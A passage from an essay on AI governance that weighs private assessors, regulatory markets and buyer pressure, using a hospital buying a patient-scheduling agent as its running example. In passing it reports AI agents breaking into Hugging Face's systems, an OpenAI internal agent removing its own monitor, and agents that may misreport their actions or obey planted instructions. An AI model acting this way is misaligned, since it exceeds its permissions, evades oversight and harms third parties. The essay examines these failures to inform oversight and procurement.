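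Buyers' choices are least able to protect people who aren't customers. Hugging Face had no contract through which it could have required OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests, and no hospital would have paid extra to protect Hugging Face. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that the public bears the costs of unsafe decisions by AI developers, and he called for liability and regulation. Victims can sue afterward, and a class action in San Francisco already alleges that the July break-in violated a California computer-fraud law. But they can't bargain with a supplier beforehand if they don't know its agents will break into their systems.

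Supporters of private governance argue first that it moves faster than regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI. Illinois, for example, will not require an audit until 2028, whereas METR had staff inside Anthropic a few weeks after the company promised to admit outside evaluators. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, warning that an early response can entrench ineffective policies.

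They also argue that expertise is scarce. President Trump said it is very hard to find people who can "get into these models" because they are so complex. This argument is less convincing, because a government can pay to hire such people. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos when EU officials had no access to it, and its later tests of Astra found a problem that OpenAI's own tests had not.

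The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture their regulators and use them for their own benefit. AI has so few experts that they are bound to move between industry and regulators. One of the people who wrote the Carnegie report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Private assessors face the same pressure, and face it more directly when the supplier can end their access. Concern about capture is therefore a reason to watch both regulators and private assessors, and doesn't favour the private assessors.

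The complaint about paperwork is stronger against the European rules than against SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties and lets suppliers put the required information in a system card that they would publish anyway. The European rules call for separate documents for authorities, vendors and the public, and this is even harder to justify because the version for vendors can omit the test results.

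Some proposals, including the one by Moreira Tomei and colleagues, try to keep the advantages of both market-based and regulation-based governance. Dean Ball, the Carnegie adviser who is now at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that private bodies under government supervision should certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

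### Licensing private regulators

The most developed combination of markets and regulation is the "regulatory market", which Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, first proposed in 2019. They set it out again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, such as continuous monitoring instead of yearly inspections. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

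In the hospital example, the government might require that agents with access to patient records obey fewer than one in 100,000 planted instructions. One regulator could rely on testing, and another could require software that blocks suspicious messages. Officials would not need to know which method is better, as long as they could measure how often the agents obeyed planted instructions.

The main difficulty is measuring the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, a regulator would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, and attackers would soon change their methods. The problem is much worse for catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one could both go ten years without a disaster, so the government could not tell them apart by their outcomes.

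Competition between private regulators could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. The threat is credible only if the government can recognise poor work, which requires some of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply. There must also be enough regulators that closing one wouldn't leave developers without oversight, and only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models today.

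Existing laws contain separate pieces of this scheme. California's SB 813 provides for state-approved assessors but doesn't require developers to hire them, while Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't license auditors. Recommendations that the California governor published on 18 November would come closer to combining these pieces. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Hadfield was one of the advisers. The legislature would have to turn the proposals into law and decide how much customers may read about the testing.

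## Deciding on incomplete evidence, and whether buyers' choices change suppliers

The hospital group can't wait for California to turn the governor's proposals into law, because its vendor wants an answer. For most of its eight questions, the group still has only someone's claim to go on. It needs to decide how much to trust each claim and what to do about the questions it can't settle.

### How much a claim is worth

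The hospital can weigh a claim by asking how often a careless supplier would make it too. For example, it may want to know whether a supplier monitors its own internal agents. If it has no idea either way, it can picture 200 suppliers, 100 that monitor their agents and 100 that don't (all numbers here are invented). Of the suppliers that monitor, 95 publish a statement saying so, and so do 40 of those that don't, perhaps because they count a few spot checks as monitoring. Since 95 of the 135 statements are true, reading one raises the probability that the supplier monitors its agents from 50% to about 70%.

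Now suppose that an outside assessor confirms the statement. Of the suppliers that monitor their agents, 90% would obtain this confirmation, compared with 5% of those that don't. About 86 of the 95 true statements and 2 of the 40 false ones would be confirmed, so the probability that the supplier monitors its agents rises to about 98%. The confirmation is much stronger evidence than the statement alone because a careless supplier can rarely get it, even though a careful supplier is slightly less likely to obtain it than to publish the statement.

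This calculation assumes the two signals are independent, meaning that a careless supplier that has misled the public is no more likely than other careless suppliers to mislead the assessor. If the assessor mainly read the supplier's own documents, half of the 40 false statements might pass, and the probability would be only 81%. A launch post that repeats the system card adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 70%.

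In the same example, 65 suppliers say nothing about whether they monitor their agents, and only 5 of them do. A supplier's silence therefore lowers the probability that it monitors its agents from 50% to 8%. But that depends on nearly every supplier that monitors its agents saying so, as the theory of unravelling predicts. If only half of them did, silence would lower the probability to just 45%.

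A missing confirmation works the same way. With the numbers above, a supplier that publishes the statement but has no confirmation has only a 20% chance of monitoring its agents. But there are few assessors, and most suppliers have never had this claim checked. If only 20% of careful suppliers and 1% of careless ones had a confirmation, its absence would lower the probability from 70% to 66%, while its presence would still raise it to 98%.

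Nobody has measured the real percentages, so the hospital shouldn't rely too heavily on its own estimates. It can still usefully compare how likely careful and careless suppliers are to make a given claim. Both are about equally likely to write that they take safety seriously, so that statement doesn't help distinguish them. A count of monitored runs and serious alerts is harder to invent. The hospital should also check exactly what a claim covers. For example, OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in October when one of them removed its own monitor.

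### What to do about unanswered questions

The hospital needs more than a probability to decide, because it can often reduce the damage without learning the answer. The table matches each gap to a response.

| What the hospital can't establish | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new kind of hostile letter would fool the agent | Narrower permissions | Misuse of whatever the agent can still reach |
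| Whether the agent reports its own actions accurately | The hospital's own logs, which the agent can't edit | Staff find the problem only afterwards |
| How often it makes rare clinical errors | A nurse approves risky messages | Nurses miss some errors |
| Whether the supplier will withdraw or change the model, or weaken its policy | A second supplier and a manual fallback | Both suppliers may fail together |
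| How the supplier supervises the agents that could reach customers' data | Send less data and keep it for less time | Exposure of the data it does send |
| How a new version behaves on the ward | Delay until the tests are complete | Failures too rare for the tests |
| Who in the chain receives patient records, and on what terms | No purchase | None from this agent |

Narrowing an agent's permissions often reduces risk more than switching to a safer model would. Suppose the agent can open all the group's 500,000 patient records, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks it and copies everything it can reach. On average, that exposes 5,000 records a year. If the agent can open only the records of the 300 patients with appointments in the next two days, the average falls to 3. A safer model would have to cut the chance of a hijack from 1% to 0.0006% to achieve the same result.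 New patients appear on the list every day, so the benefit of narrower permissions shrinks if an attacker goes unnoticed for weeks. The hospital therefore also needs to watch its logs.

A nurse who spent 20 seconds approving each of 1,000 messages a day would need five and a half hours, and she would probably stop reading carefully. Checking only the 50 that mention a dose or a test result would take her 17 minutes.

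Other companies have been restoring human approval too. In a July survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 75% of companies with autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live software after automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August, according to Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). Some of the fall may come from a different mix of respondents, and Plumb links it to weaknesses in the tools for judging agents rather than to any incident.

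A second supplier may protect the hospital against losing the service, but not against a leak. Suppliers can also fail at the same time. On 3 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had outages on the same morning. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that a Memphis data centre run by SpaceX had failed, that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, and that some people suspected users who had lost service had then overloaded OpenAI. Nobody had confirmed that explanation. A hospital should still ask whether its two suppliers share data centres, and make sure staff can telephone patients if neither works.

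Delay makes sense only if the hospital expects to learn something from it. The hospital could learn how the agent behaves by testing it on invented patients for six more weeks. Waiting until 2028 for the first Illinois audit would mean two years without the agent, and the audit would cover only whether the supplier follows its own framework.

#### The hospital's decision

On this evidence, the hospital should buy a limited version of the agent. This version can read the appointment list and send appointment changes from fixed templates. It can forward test results to the patient's doctor with the laboratory's original report attached, but a nurse must approve any wording it adds. It can't search the full records system, send free text to patients or email anyone outside the group.

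Before the agent goes live, the vendor has to name every company in the chain, show that each has signed terms covering patient records, and accept the clauses on incidents and model changes. If the vendor won't name the companies or prove that they signed, the hospital shouldn't buy. If it refuses only the yearly report on the supplier's safety testing, the hospital can go ahead, because the agent's narrow permissions matter more than that report. The hospital should write down its reasons and review them after three months, after any serious incident, and whenever the model changes.

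The hospital still won't know what the scoring rewarded in training or how well the supplier supervises its own agents. It has accepted this because less now depends on the answers. But the supplier has made its sale, so it has little new reason to improve the scoring or the supervision.

### Do buyers reward safety?

Buyers can discipline suppliers only if they receive information about safety, believe it, act on it and can switch suppliers. If half of buyers met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 16 would meet all four.

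Buyers say they care about some of this information. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in late July. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% of managers rated accurate output very important in choosing an AI platform, 75% rated security, privacy and data handling that highly, and 73% did so for legal and compliance requirements. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors. But a supplier could fully satisfy a customer on data handling and still leave its own riskiest tests unmonitored.

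Buyers also seem to have become more trusting. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that about 80% of 100 executives surveyed at large companies were comfortable using models hosted directly by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. The survey came out in January, before the year's main incidents, and its sample was not random. The investment firm that published it owns part of OpenAI. The survey also does not show whether the executives had checked anything or had just grown used to the product.

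It is harder to tell whether buyers act on what they learn. In Morning Consult's survey, 48% of the largest companies that had changed their AI setup gave security or data governance as a major reason, and 22% gave lower cost. But respondents may prefer to say that they put security before price. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that one chief executive told Axios the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

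Some buyers choose on safety, but whether the market as a whole appears to reward it depends on how suppliers are ranked. In VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*, an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks credited Anthropic with giving safety and security much more priority than its rivals. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4 in the summer's AI Safety Index and OpenAI 2.28, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Yet among 162 companies that named a main platform for building agents in August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, 33% chose OpenAI and 11% chose Anthropic, as Marshall found in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). Anthropic, however, earned much more revenue than OpenAI that quarter.

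### How hard it is to leave

Most large customers already have alternative suppliers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year before. Okta, which sells login software, found in its usage data that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. Customers can also leave gradually. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from usage charges, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a customer can move part of its work to another supplier without cancelling anything.

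Moving an existing application to another model is much harder. In October, VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether they had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% had. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. For 45%, either performance fell and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model.

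Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit one model's behavior, and another model may respond differently to all of them. PayPal reduced its use of fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples) partly because it would have to repeat the work with each new model. The hospital's vendor would also have to repeat the clinical tests.

A threat to leave is most credible before the hospital has built anything, which is also when it knows least about the supplier. If switching would cost the vendor $200,000 and a safer supplier would save it $50,000 a year in expected losses, the vendor would need four years to recover the cost. Both suppliers would have replaced their models many times by then. The survey had no question about why companies had switched, so its results can't show how many did so for safety.

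### OpenAI's best quarter

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, three weeks into the third quarter. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and about $10 billion in the third, according to figures from The Information repeated in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Quarterly growth rose from 18% to 49%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the increase to new models, lower prices and agents. The figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

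This doesn't show that buyers were indifferent. The whole market was growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. If OpenAI's revenue would otherwise have grown by 60%, the incident cost it about $700 million in three months, and nobody outside the company could see that loss. Many customers had also signed contracts before July, and some may have responded by restricting their agents, which barely affects a supplier's income.

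Anthropic isn't a clean comparison, because on 30 July it disclosed break-ins by its own models. Its growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to models that customers disliked, strong competition from Astra and a dispute over how long Anthropic kept customers' data.

The figures do show that any penalty was too small to stop OpenAI from having its best quarter so far. An executive there who looked only at sales would have seen little reason to spend more on preventing the next break-in. To find out what buyers did, researchers would need records of lost bids and cancelled contracts, or a survey of why customers left.

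### Safety for people who aren't customers

Another limit on what buyers can achieve, even with better information, is that they have little financial reason to pay for protecting others. Suppose that monitoring every hacking test would cost a supplier $20 million a year and prevent, on average, $5 million of losses to its customers and $50 million of losses to others, such as companies that its agents might attack. The total benefit clearly exceeds the cost, but customers who knew all these figures would together pay no more than $5 million, so a supplier that relied on them to fund the monitoring wouldn't do it.

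Even the $5 million may be hard to collect, because each customer would rather let the others pay. In Tsoy's model, too, the firms may all be willing to pay for more safety but fail to get it because they negotiate separately. The supplier in the model also invests less in safety when it charges per use than when it charges a subscription. Per-use pricing, which makes it easy for Anthropic's customers to leave, may therefore weaken a supplier's incentive to invest in safety, at least for the everyday errors that Tsoy studies.

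The clearest recent case of buyers changing a supplier's practice served their own interest in confidentiality. Anthropic had started keeping traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attackers who spread their work over many sessions. Much of the benefit goes to the attackers' potential victims. Regulated customers accepted the reason for keeping the data but couldn't use the models on those terms, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic gave these customers control of the logs and the job of reviewing warnings from its automated detection. This keeps the customers' data confidential, but potential victims now depend on the customers' staff to read the warnings.

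Defenders of market-based governance reply that much of the harm a supplier does to strangers eventually hurts the supplier too, for example by damaging its reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. This gives suppliers a reason to care about one another's safety, but it also means that a careless supplier bears only part of the damage it does.

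Victims can also sue, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* confirms that Anthropic expects they might. A company can lose at most what it is worth, which for Anthropic was $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. That is plenty to deter ordinary negligence but not enough for the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same filing. Victims can recover money only if they find out whose agent harmed them and can prove it. Insurers pass on the cost of such claims through premiums, but only for claims they agree to cover.

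Investors could also press for safety. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies loses money when one of them harms another. But the fund would have little power over Anthropic, where a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's legal form does require it to balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and that AI needs a second prospectus.

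Large public buyers have the best reason to pay for the safety of people who aren't their suppliers' customers. A government that runs hospitals, courts and tax offices pays when an attack closes any of them, no matter whose agent was responsible. But it may also have other priorities. In February, the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute over military use of its models, according to TechTarget. A government that did want to protect outsiders could require its suppliers to monitor every hacking test and promptly warn anyone their agents attack, customer or not.
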